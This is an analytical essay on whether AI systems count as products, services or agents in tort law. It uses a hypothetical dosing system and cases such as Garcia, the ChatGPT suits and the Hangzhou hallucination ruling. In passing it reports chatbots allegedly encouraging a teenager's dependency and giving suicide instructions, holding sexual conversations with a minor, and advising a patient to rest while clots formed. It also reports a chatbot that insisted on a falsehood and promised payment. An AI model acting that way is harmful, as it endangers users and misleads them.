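# Should the legal category of an AI system depend on its autonomy and opacity?

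## Products, services and agents in liability law

Liability law, most of which is called tort law in English-speaking countries, determines who pays when one party's activity injures another. It has no single rule, so a patient injured in surgery, a driver whose brakes fail and a pedestrian hit by a delivery van sue different people and have to prove different things. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are hard to classify under these rules because the same software can resemble a product that a company sells, a service that it performs, or a worker to whom someone has given a task. Courts and legislatures therefore have to decide whether to treat it as a product, a service or something like an agent, and this legal category determines which liability rules apply. Arguments over the choice often concern the system's autonomy and opacity. Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without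 a human approving each step. Opacity is the extent to which developers, users or courts cannot find out why a system produced a given result.

Much of the debate comes from the United States, where judges made most tort law and each state has its own version. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of this law called Restatements, which courts often cite although they are not binding.

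Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to calculate doses of a blood thinner from each patient's weight, kidney function and test results. A patient with failing kidneys receives three times the correct dose and has a brain haemorrhage. The system's legal category, whether product, service or agent, affects whom the patient can sue and what the patient must prove.

### What the injured patient must prove

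If the system counts as part of a service, the usual rule is fault liability, or negligence. The patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. Courts often judge reasonable care by the profession's own standards. In an April 2026 article on AI cases, the law firm Epstein Becker Green describes the service approach as an inquiry into the people and organisations that designed, deployed and maintained the system.

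In 2024 the American Law Institute approved a Restatement that changes the standard of care in medicine. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), an article in JAMA, describes the change as a shift from customary practice towards reasonable care. The Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) quotes the text: doctors owe "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers". The difference between customary and reasonable care can decide a case. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974) an eye specialist had followed the custom of not screening patients under 40 for glaucoma, a risk of about one in 25,000 at that age. A 32-year-old patient went blind, and the Washington Supreme Court found the specialist negligent despite the custom. The new Restatement does not go that far. It normally requires an expert witness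 to establish the breach. It also lets a doctor cite compliance with an authoritative guideline as evidence of good care, but a patient cannot use departure from the guideline to establish bad care.

So the overdosed patient would sue the doctor or nurse who handled the dose. The patient would also sue the hospital, both for its staff's mistakes and for its own, such as buying a poor system or ignoring earlier alarms. The patient could also sue the system's developer for careless design or testing. If everyone took reasonable care, the patient would receive no compensation.

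Product liability makes the makers and sellers of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. American courts developed it because negligence law protected consumers poorly. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune 2024) describes how injured people at first needed a contract with the manufacturer before they could sue, and later had to prove carelessness with evidence that was in the manufacturer's files. In 1963 the California Supreme Court held manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and section 402A of the Second Restatement spread that rule to almost every state within years.

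The patient must still prove one of three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect occurs when one copy departs from the intended design, for example, if a corrupted file at this hospital altered the table of kidney limits. A design defect is present in every copy, as when the developer never built in a ceiling on the dose. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk, such as poor accuracy for patients on dialysis. Chagal-Feferkorn (2019), in *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*, expects most harm from decision-making algorithms to involve design defects, since a coding problem affects the whole product line. The main defendant is the developer, along with any distributor. The hospital is usually not a defendant in this part of the case, because courts have mostly treated hospitals as providers of care, not sellers of the equipment they use.

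Harm alone does not prove a defect, which is important for systems that work with probabilities. Chagal-Feferkorn imagines 100 patients with an illness that, if untreated, clears up in 99 of them and kills one. Each needless treatment counts as 10 units of harm and a death as 100. Treating everyone would therefore do at least 990 units of harm, compared with 100 for treating no one. An algorithm that recommends no treatment makes the better choice and works as it should, even though one patient dies.

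The agent-like category rests on vicarious liability, under which one party pays for a wrong done by another who acts for it. The party who pays need not have breached any duty of its own, as the online casebook in H2O's *Restatement (Second) of Agency on Respondeat Superior* explains. The standard case is employment, where the claimant must prove that the employee committed a tort and did so within the scope of the job. In *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC* (Horton, 2024), Maine's highest court affirmed judgment for the employer of a restaurant worker who had shouted a racial slur at two customers in the car park, because the worker was not serving any purpose of the business and so was outside that scope. Under the Restatement rule that the court applied, however, an employee who does assigned work carelessly, or even against instructions, is still within the scope of the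 job.

Vicarious liability does not ordinarily cover the acts of independent contractors. In an example from the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, a homeowner is not liable when a plumber, who is an independent contractor, causes a crash on the way to the house. Vicarious liability also differs from a principal's liability for its own negligence in choosing or supervising someone. The H2O casebook gives the example of a pizza shop that knowingly hires a driver who likes to drive blindfolded.

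Treating software like an agent is more a proposal than a practice. If a court adopted it, the overdosed patient would sue the hospital as principal and would have to show that the dose was wrongful, presumably because a competent pharmacist would have avoided it. The patient would not need to prove that a manager was careless or that the design was flawed. It is less clear that the hospital is the right principal, because an employer has the right to control how the work gets done, and here the hospital chooses the patients but the developer controls how the dose is calculated.

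### Why "strict" product liability often comes close to fault

Strict liability means liability without proof of carelessness. It works well for manufacturing defects, because a court can compare the faulty product with its intended design. In a design defect case, the court must judge the design itself and has no obvious standard to compare it with.

Section 402A used the consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Many courts found this test vague. For design cases, the Third Restatement (1998) replaced it with a risk-utility test, which weighs the danger that a safer design would remove against what that design would cost. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and its omission makes the product "not reasonably safe".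 New Jersey's official jury instructions describe the alternative as "practical, feasible, and safer overall".

This is very nearly the test for negligence, and by design. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, recount how they drafted the section as the Restatement's reporters. They took its substance from Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, on which a person is careless for omitting a precaution if

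B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. They kept the words "negligence" and "fault" out of the rule itself because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability and might have rejected the draft unread.

In a design case, the precaution is the alternative design, and the right-hand side is the expected harm it would remove. Suppose, using invented figures, that without a ceiling on doses the dosing system causes ten serious overdoses a year across all hospitals, at $500,000 each. A ceiling would prevent eight of them, saving $4 million. It would cost $300,000 a year to maintain and do $1.2 million of harm by delaying high doses for some patients who need them. The ceiling's total cost of $1.5 million is less than the $4 million it saves, so the design without it is defective. If the delays did $4.5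 million of harm instead, the design would not be defective, and the patient with the haemorrhage would lose on this ground even though a ceiling would have prevented the injury.

The test for defective design compares a product with a better version of the same product. Twerski and Henderson reject what they call category liability, in which a court condemns a whole type of product because its total risks outweigh its total benefits. Most American courts also do not hold a seller to knowledge that became available only after the sale. Warning cases have moved in the same direction, and in most states the duty to warn covers only risks that the maker knew or should have known about.

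Scholars disagree about how far this shift has gone. Twerski and Henderson find that in the overwhelming majority of states a design claim reaches a jury only with plausible evidence of a reasonable alternative. Clune counts about half the states as having dropped or restricted the consumer expectations test, which leaves it available in the rest. He also objects that the newer test restores obstacles that product liability was meant to remove. Both counts can be right, since a court may instruct the jury on consumer expectations and still dismiss cases that lack an alternative design. Twerski and Henderson, however, are assessing a test they helped draft. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 (PLD) keeps a test based on the safety that a person is entitled to expect.

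Classifying an AI system as a product still shifts the focus from the developer's conduct to the system itself, and it lets the claimant sue sellers along the chain of sale without having a contract with them. Liability also stays strict where a product plainly malfunctions, and for AI that exception could be large. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, points out that the Third Restatement treats a malfunction as a departure from what the maker manifestly intended. An airbag that opens under the specified conditions has done what its maker intended, even if the passenger gets hurt. But developers tend to write AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash", so every crash departs from the intention, however good the engineering. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures and would return to asking what properly warned consumers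 expect. A developer that told its dosing system never to exceed a safe dose could, on the Third Restatement's wording, face strict liability for every overdose, while a rival that set no such goal would face the risk-utility test.

### Autonomy and opacity come apart

A system can be autonomous without being opaque, or opaque without being autonomous. Chagal-Feferkorn describes old windmills in which a stronger wind shook the hopper harder, feeding more grain to the stones. Such a mill adjusted its own operation without anyone's approval, and any miller could see how. Conversely, a neural network that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, who then decides, has little autonomy but may be thoroughly opaque.

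Autonomy and opacity often occur together in modern AI systems. CLM, an insurance-claims association, gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates through an intersection when it should have stopped. Engineers can reconstruct what the car did from its logs, but they cannot explain why, because the decision came from millions of learned numerical weights that no programmer wrote. People who argue from such an example can easily mistake the effects of opacity for those of autonomy, or the reverse.

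The dosing system can be built in four versions that keep the properties separate.

| | Staff can check its reasons | Staff cannot check its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **It advises**; a clinician approves each dose | Checkable adviser | Opaque adviser |
| **It acts**; it sets the infusion pump itself | Checkable controller | Opaque controller |

The checkable versions show the calculation that actually produced the dose, which a pharmacist can follow line by line, while the opaque versions give only a number.

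Under the service rules, a system's autonomy affects where the patient looks for carelessness. With the checkable adviser, an obvious defendant is a nurse who approved the dose when they could have seen that the calculation left out the kidney result. With the opaque adviser, the nurse saw only a number, so the dispute is over whether a competent clinician would have relied on it without comparing it with the normal range. With either controller, no one made a decision at the bedside, so the patient has to look at how the hospital chose the system and set its limits, or at how the developer tested it.

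In a product claim, the developer is the main defendant for all four versions, which differ mostly in the evidence available. If the calculation is visible, the patient can see that the kidney limit is wrong and how to correct it. If the version is opaque, the patient may have to rely on evidence observable from outside, such as the missing ceiling. The developer of an adviser will also argue that the clinician was supposed to catch the error.

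An agency claim suits AI systems that control an action better than those that only advise a person. An advisory system is more like a junior colleague whose suggestion a senior colleague approved, and the wrong may be the senior's. Opacity should matter little to an agency claim, because an employer is liable for an employee who runs a red light while driving for work, whether or not anyone can explain the lapse.

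It is uncertain how courts would handle any of this. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a 2026 law-firm report, finds little case law on injuries from health care AI tools and notes that developers, manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians may all have contributed to a single decision.

### Two opposite claims

One claim is that autonomy and opacity bring AI under product law. The argument from autonomy is that if no user approves each step, the developer is best placed to prevent the harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, would declare the most capable general-purpose models to be products. It leaves out conventional software that only follows predetermined rules. Developers could not use as a defence that the model "acted autonomously". In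 judging whether a model is defective, a court would consider whether its controls suited its level of autonomy, ranging from approval of each action to preset limits for models that run by themselves. Autonomy here mainly raises the standard for a system that is already a product. The bill also exempts models built for a single well-defined task, so a purpose-built dosing system would probably fall outside it in all four versions.

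The argument from opacity extends one of the original reasons for product liability. Courts stopped requiring proof of carelessness partly because factory production had become too complicated for an injured consumer to investigate, and a neural network is harder to investigate than a factory. Geistfeld (2026) reports in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many scholars go further. They infer from opacity that a defect will usually be as hard to prove as negligence, and conclude that commercial suppliers should pay for the harm their systems cause without proof of either. This would go beyond product liability, which requires a defect. Geistfeld objects that many victims already have health insurance, that buyers would pay for a second layer of cover through higher prices, and that the gain in safety might not justify the cost.

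The opposite claim is that the same properties take AI out of product law. In 2017 the European Parliament resolved that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can count as "simple tools in the hands of other actors", and it suggested a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated. Chagal-Feferkorn collects similar proposals from scholars, such as judging a driverless car against a reasonable human driver or treating IBM's Watson in medicine like a medical student. On this view, the autonomous controller would leave product law even though it can be checked, while the opaque system that only advises might stay. That result is odd if the concern is that claimants cannot prove their case.

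Opacity is a separate argument for treating an AI system as a service rather than a product, but it also counts against the service category. A patient who cannot learn why the system chose a dose may be unable to identify the defect or show that another design would have chosen better. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, adds that a claimant must show foreseeability in negligence as well as in product liability, and AI companies often say that they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (2024) finds that opaque medical AI challenges traditional ideas of human fault and also calls for changes to product liability. If opacity prevents proof under both categories, reclassifying the system does not help the patient.

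Each claim needs a threshold, a level of autonomy or opacity at which a system would change category, and some lawyers doubt that such a level exists. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that courts can often decide cases despite opacity by applying objective standards, such as reasonable conduct or defective design, that do not depend on how the system reached its decision. They also think it unworkable to treat all AI as a product or all of it as a service, and would let the rule vary with the application and the type of harm. Under that approach, the four dosing systems would presumably share a category, because they do the same job on the same ward and can cause the same overdose.

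## How courts decide whether software is a product

American courts have mostly decided whether software is a product by asking whether it has a physical form, whether its seller mass-markets it, and whether the injury came from the way it works or from the ideas it conveys, without mentioning autonomy or opacity. They could use these tests because Section 402A of the Second Restatement never defines "product". Its commentary gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair.

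### Charts, mushrooms and a definition

The early hard cases were about information printed on paper. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a small plane crashed near Martinsburg, West Virginia. The pilot's navigation chart wrongly showed that the local airport had a full instrument landing system, the radio equipment that guides a plane down to the runway in poor visibility. Jeppesen, the chart's publisher, argued that it provided a service. The federal appeals court in New York held that the charts were products because Jeppesen mass-produced them and sold them to pilots generally. The court contrasted them with an architect's plans, or other data that a firm supplies to one client under an individual arrangement. A company that sells thousands of copies can spread the cost of an accident across the price of all of them, which was one of the original reasons for strict liability.

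Two years later, in *Fluor v. Jeppesen*, a California court considered whether strict liability depends on a product's physical form. A corporate jet had flown into a hill on its approach to Saranac Lake, New York. Jeppesen's chart omitted the hill, although it was the highest ground near the airport and the company's own standards called for showing it. Jeppesen argued that strict liability covers only things whose physical properties make them dangerous, and that a sheet of paper is harmless. The court rejected this argument, saying that hardly anything on sale could be more lethal than a navigation aid with that omission.

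In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to treat a book's contents as a product. Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose what to eat and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. The book's paper and binding were a product, but nothing was wrong with them, and the judges feared that strict liability for ideas would deter authors and publishers. They distinguished the chart cases by saying that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use a compass. In a footnote, they added that software might be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

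The comparison is not entirely convincing, because a forager who holds a mushroom up against a photograph is using the guide much as a pilot uses a chart. Still, the distinction between function and information has lasted. It gives a fairly clear answer for the hospital dosing system, since staff act on its number and do not read it for its ideas, but not for a general chatbot, which can calculate a dose in one sentence and discuss the ethics of sedation in the next.

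Section 402A did not define "product", but section 19 of the Third Restatement (1998) defines it as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, also count as products if people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible goods. Services are not products, even when sold commercially. The commentary leaves software largely to the courts, but notes that sales law already distinguished mass-marketed programs from custom-written ones. Generative AI is hard to classify this way because the developer offers the same system to millions of people, but the system composes an answer for each request.

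In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind a risk score that New Jersey courts used when deciding whom to release before trial. She alleged that a man released under that system had murdered her son. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the score was not a product, because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and it consisted of information and recommendations. The score was easy to explain, with a short list of factors and published weights, and a judge decided whether to release each defendant.

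None of these outcomes depended on opacity. A paper chart is a product, but a book or risk score whose workings are just as open is not. Autonomy strengthens the case for product status when the output takes effect without anyone first reading it as information. It might have made a difference in *Rodgers*, because the court could hardly have called the score a recommendation if it had released defendants by itself. The same is true of a chart that feeds an autopilot directly or a dosing system that sets the pump.

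### Social media, one feature at a time

For decades courts decided most software disputes under contract law, applying the terms that users accept. According to *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026), this began to change with lawsuits over social media. As late as March 2023, in *Jacobs v. Meta*, a California trial court found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", although it did not consider whether the recommendation algorithms might themselves be products.

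That omission became central to the federal litigation over social media addiction, which gathered claims on behalf of young users from across the country. The companies argued that their platforms were services and that product law could not apply to them. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to classify whole platforms. She asked instead whether each allegedly defective feature resembled tangible property or was closer to ideas, content and free expression. She found that weak age checks and parental controls resembled tangible property, since they have obvious counterparts in physical goods, such as child-resistant medicine bottles.

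The judge held that a separate law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, barred the product claims about some of the more sophisticated features, namely recommendation algorithms and endless feeds. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for publishing what other people post, and the most autonomous part of the platform escaped product liability for that reason. A human editor choosing those posts, or an algorithm that anyone could inspect, would have had the same protection.

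A California state court had reached the opposite conclusion on classification a month earlier. In coordinated proceedings, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that social media platforms "are not 'products'" for product liability purposes but let the negligence claims continue. The first of those cases to produce a verdict was *K.G.M. v. Meta*. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, unpredictable rewards and recommendation engines for her addiction, depression and suicidal thoughts. Meta argued that the First Amendment protected its choices about how to present content. Kuhl refused to dismiss the case on that ground, and on March 25, 2026 the jury found for the plaintiff.

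Accounts of the verdict differ. Epstein Becker Green describes a jury that "applied product liability logic to algorithmic design". McWaters and Stubblefield, relying on an Associated Press report, write that the jury found the companies negligent in designing and operating their platforms, and this negligence a substantial factor in the harm. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending product liability to these features, also describes a negligence verdict and treats product status in California as unsettled. The negligence account fits the history of the case much better, since the 2023 ruling had already rejected the product theory. The two descriptions overlap, because a jury answers nearly the same question in a careless design claim as in a risk-utility claim. *K.G.M.* shows that plaintiffs can take a design to a jury and win after a court has refused to call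 it a product, but it is not authority for calling an algorithm a product.

The features in *K.G.M.* were also mostly easy to understand. Anyone can see that a feed has no end or that the next video starts by itself, without interpreting a neural network. Greater transparency would probably have changed little except for the recommendation engines, where it could have given either side better evidence.

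### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A court in Florida applied the feature-by-feature method to generative AI. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to chatbots on Character A.I., an app on which users talk with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company argued strict liability could not apply because the chatbot was software and not a tangible good. Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument on May 21, 2025.

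Conway began with the rule that ideas, images and words are generally not products. Earlier courts had used that rule to dismiss suits over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing and over Dungeons & Dragons books. She then considered *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who blamed the driver's app for being distracting. A Florida trial court had treated that app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not an idea in it.

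Garcia's complaint objected to the app's content, specifically sexual conversations and what the characters said about suicide. It also alleged that the app was defectively designed because it did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. She held that Character A.I. was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned flaws in the app itself and not the ideas it conveyed.

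The holding is narrower than some accounts suggest. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the complaint's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. Her ruling, as a federal trial judge applying Florida law, also does not bind other courts. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the decision as confirmation that courts are carrying the method over from social media to standalone AI systems. The reasoning carries over easily, but one ruling is weak evidence of a trend.

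The distinction between design and expression may carry over to chatbots too easily, because a plaintiff can restate almost any complaint about what a chatbot said as a complaint that the developer failed to install a filter. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes plaintiffs doing roughly this by targeting safeguards, default settings and marketing to avoid a dispute over whether the output is protected expression. Chatbot characters' human mannerisms are especially hard to classify, because someone designed the characters to have them, but they consist largely of the words the characters produce.

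The system's autonomy weakened a defence to the product claim, although it was not Conway's reason for calling the app a product. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway allowed them to assert their users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about content moderation. Barrett explained that when a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out a choice that people made. If the owners instead let an AI tool decide what counts as hateful, it is less clear that any human has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character A.I. was closer to the second situation.

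If human writers had instead scripted every line, as they do for characters in older video games, the missing age check would still be a flaw in the app, so that part of the product ruling would probably survive. But the company's free-speech defence would be much stronger, and more of the case would look like a complaint about ideas. If engineers could have fully explained every reply, Conway's reasoning would not have needed to change, because the alleged defects were visible without looking inside the system.

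She also found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, which was enough for a duty of care in negligence. She kept Google in the case as an alleged component maker because the complaint claimed it had contributed technology to the underlying model and helped to integrate it. In July 2025 the court refused to certify an early appeal. The case then settled as part of a group of agreements covering four states, according to *the warning label*, from the forecasting newsletter scenarica. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

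### Is ChatGPT a product?

Most of the later litigation concerns OpenAI's ChatGPT. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered at least nine lawsuits against the company to be coordinated as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Murphy 2026). They include *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged emotional dependency and gave him instructions for hanging. McWaters and Stubblefield cite the title of the coordinated cases as further evidence that courts are accepting product liability arguments against AI platforms. This inference seems weak, because the title describes the plaintiffs' claims and the order dealt with managing the cases together. The judge also put challenges to the pleadings on hold, and courts usually decide whether software is a product when they rule on those challenges.

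A federal ruling in April 2026 also left the question open. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a case about two deaths while related state cases went ahead, reasoning that the state proceedings would not resolve every claim.

OpenAI and Google dispute product status directly. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarises the company's position that ChatGPT cannot be a product, let alone a defective one. Google's argument in a California case about a man's suicide depends more on how the technology works. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports the company's contention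 that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability. Google is therefore using variability as a reason to keep AI out of product law.

Scenarica explains well where that argument holds and where it doesn't. Two cars of the same model have the same steering column design, but two identical prompts can produce different answers. A plaintiff therefore has trouble proving a manufacturing defect, because the developer specified no answer from which the harmful one departed. The plaintiff can still challenge the design by asking how often the model gives dangerous advice across thousands of similar conversations, and whether a different configuration would give it less often. Geistfeld would not fully accept the point about manufacturing defects, because he reads the Third Restatement to mean that a developer that sets a broad safety goal has specified something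 from which an output can depart.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in Illinois on March 4, 2026, takes a different approach. The insurer alleges that a litigant without a lawyer used ChatGPT to produce meritless filings, at least one of which cited a nonexistent case. It wants OpenAI to pay the resulting costs. Epstein Becker Green list the claims as interference with a contract, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law. In its complaint, the insurer notes that ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination but has no licence to practise in Illinois or anywhere else.

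These claims treat ChatGPT as something like a professional adviser. One practical reason for choosing them may be that product liability mainly compensates for injury to people and damage to property, and an insurer's legal bills are neither. But a similar claim can also follow a physical injury. In July 2026 Scott Winters sued OpenAI for negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine, alleging that ChatGPT had repeatedly told him to rest while blood clots were forming. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was never meant to replace a healthcare provider and that its terms warn users of this. Scenarica takes this reply as a sign that OpenAI is already arguing in terms of product law. But warnings also matter in negligence, so the reply does not show which category OpenAI has in mind.

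Among the American cases here, autonomy would most clearly change the result in *Nippon Life*. If a licensed lawyer had approved each piece of advice, the claim of unlicensed practice would mostly disappear, and any complaint would concern that lawyer's competence. It would also be hard to argue that a printed book of legal forms practises law, because it does not tailor advice to one person's dispute. Opacity matters much less, because explaining every step does not give an adviser a licence.

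No American appeals court had decided whether a generated answer is a product as of summer 2026, according to scenarica. The American Law Institute has been working since 2024 on principles on civil liability for AI, with Geistfeld as reporter. Like the Restatements, these principles would not be binding.

### The Hangzhou "hallucination" case

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court answered the question more directly, relying partly on unpredictability. The case was China's first lawsuit over an AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact. The full judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, so the court's reasoning is known mainly through summaries. The most detailed on classification is 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a legal newspaper from the court's province, Zhejiang.

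The plaintiff, Mr Liang, had registered for a general-purpose chatbot in March 2025. On June 29 he asked it about applying to a university, and it gave him inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses. Liang corrected it, but it insisted that the campus existed and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. When he supplied admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

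Liang first argued that the chatbot's promise bound the company. The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a declaration of intent, the expression of will that creates a legal obligation. It also held that the chatbot could not be the company's messenger, agent or representative. The company might still have been bound if it had used the model to set or communicate its own terms, but it had not. Ordinary social attitudes and business practice did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise, and the company had never indicated that it would stand by whatever the chatbot produced. A shop that programs a chatbot to quote its refund policy would be in a weaker position than this company, because the software would be passing on terms the shop had chosen.

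The court then had to choose between fault liability and the no-fault rule that Chinese law applies to defective products. It started from the government's interim rules on generative AI, which regulate it as a service, and gave four reasons for applying fault liability.

1. A general chatbot has no specific, fixed use, and there is no reasonable and practical standard for inspecting its quality.
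2. The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous in the sense that the Civil Code requires for no-fault liability.
3. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the system generates.
4. No-fault liability could burden providers unduly and hold back the industry.

*Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (CTILS, 2026), an English summary by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, includes the lack of inspection standards and the concern about innovation but omits the third reason. A comment printed beside the newspaper report supports including that reason. In it, Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, writes that traditional products have fairly fixed forms, functions and risks, whereas each generated answer is unique and cannot be fully reproduced.

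The third reason is open to the objection that product liability also covers failures a company cannot individually predict. A bottling company cannot foresee which bottle will burst, but product liability still applies because the company can estimate how many will burst and can improve the process. Similarly, a chatbot provider cannot predict a particular false answer, but it can measure how often false answers occur and try to reduce them. Conway considered foreseeability in this broader way when she found that releasing Character A.I. had created a general risk of harm. The Hangzhou court itself expected providers to use standard methods for improving accuracy, which assumes they have some control over the overall error rate.

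Unpredictability is also different from opacity. Chatbots usually choose among likely next words partly at random, so an engineer who understood the mechanism perfectly might still fail to predict a given answer. Unpredictability is more closely linked to autonomy, since the provider lacks control over individual answers largely because no one approves them before users see them. As CTILS explains, the court thought the provider currently lacked the technical ability to review every answer, given the huge volume of questions on every subject.

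Once the court had chosen fault liability, it set out three levels of care. Providers must strictly screen out toxic and illegal content. They must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give specific warnings at the right moment when a question touches on someone's safety or property. They must also use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable. In a commentary for the newspaper, Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains that a provider breaches its duty simply by producing illegal content, but only has to make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy.

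The company met this standard. It had placed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before it answers. CTILS adds that the model had completed the required security filings. Liang's claim also failed on other grounds. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking facts and pursuing the case, but he produced no evidence of a loss. The court also found that the false answer had not materially affected his decision. Neither side appealed.

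Liang would therefore have lost even if the chatbot had been a product, because he could not show that it had caused any harm. The court's views on classification have not yet determined who pays in any case. They also conflict with the PLD, which counts software as a product.

The court would probably have treated a more explainable chatbot the same way, because it would still have had an open-ended use and unpredictable answers, and would still have been a service under the regulations. The court might have treated a less autonomous system differently. If the company's staff had approved a fixed set of answers about universities, the company could have foreseen and controlled them, and an inspector could have checked them against the official admissions pages. Such a system might also fall outside the rules on generative AI. Most of the court's reasons for fault liability would then no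 longer apply, though the concern about burdening the industry might remain.

A system's purpose may matter more than its autonomy or opacity. CTILS reports that the court would demand stronger technical safeguards in healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship. The defendant in a case like *Garcia* would therefore face a higher standard of care in Hangzhou, although liability would apparently still depend on fault. The hospital dosing system is harder to classify under the court's reasoning. It has one defined use, pharmacists can test its answers against known safe ranges, and a wrong answer can kill. Those facts weaken the first two reasons for calling it a service, regardless of whether a nurse approves the dose or anyone can explain it.

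## Opacity as the dividing line

None of these courts made a system's legal category depend on opacity, but under one American statute, certain medical software's status as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can review the basis of its advice. Whether liability law should adopt this test depends first on why a system is opaque, because law can remove some causes of opacity but not others.

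### Secrecy, lack of expertise and inscrutability

Sometimes an AI system is opaque because its developer could explain more but chooses not to. In *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, Evans and Pasquale describe vendors of electronic health records whose contracts forbid hospitals to disclose safety problems. They also describe developers who refuse to show their training data to users or regulators and offer at most summary statistics, such as the number of patients and their conditions. The law can reduce this kind of opacity directly by ordering disclosure.

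In other cases the information is available, but the user lacks the training to use it. A nurse cannot read the dosing system's source code, although an engineer could. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) follows the sociologist Jenna Burrell in treating opacity as depending partly on the user. A legislature can require plain-language descriptions, and courts already hear expert witnesses, but paying for those experts remains a problem for the patient.

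Inscrutability is a harder problem because it remains even for a fully trained person with full access to the system. Wood and Rebera distinguish two forms. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could trace its calculations but there are far too many of them, or if the developer retrains the model before anyone can finish reviewing it. It is opaque in principle if nobody knows what its internal layers represent, or if it rewrites its own program while running. They think virtually all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque in both ways. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inside of language models, writes that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

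Developers cannot explain a system that nobody understands, even if a statute requires them to. A statute can, however, ban the sale of inscrutable systems for some uses, or require developers to constrain them with rules that people can read. Lerch's *All Agents Created Equal?* gives an example from German traffic law, which requires a self-driving vehicle to put itself in a "risk-minimal" state if it could continue only by breaking the traffic rules. Arguably, the manufacturer must write that behaviour as an explicit rule rather than leave it to training. A dose limit works the same way, since a pharmacist can read the limit even if nobody can interpret the network it constrains.

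### Where opacity affects a claim

The overdosed patient must first identify a defect, but an opaque system may contain no faulty line of code for an expert to point to. In *EU liability rules in the age of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for a Brussels think tank, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2021) suggest that the law may need to define a defect in an autonomous system by its overall failure rate rather than by the individual error.

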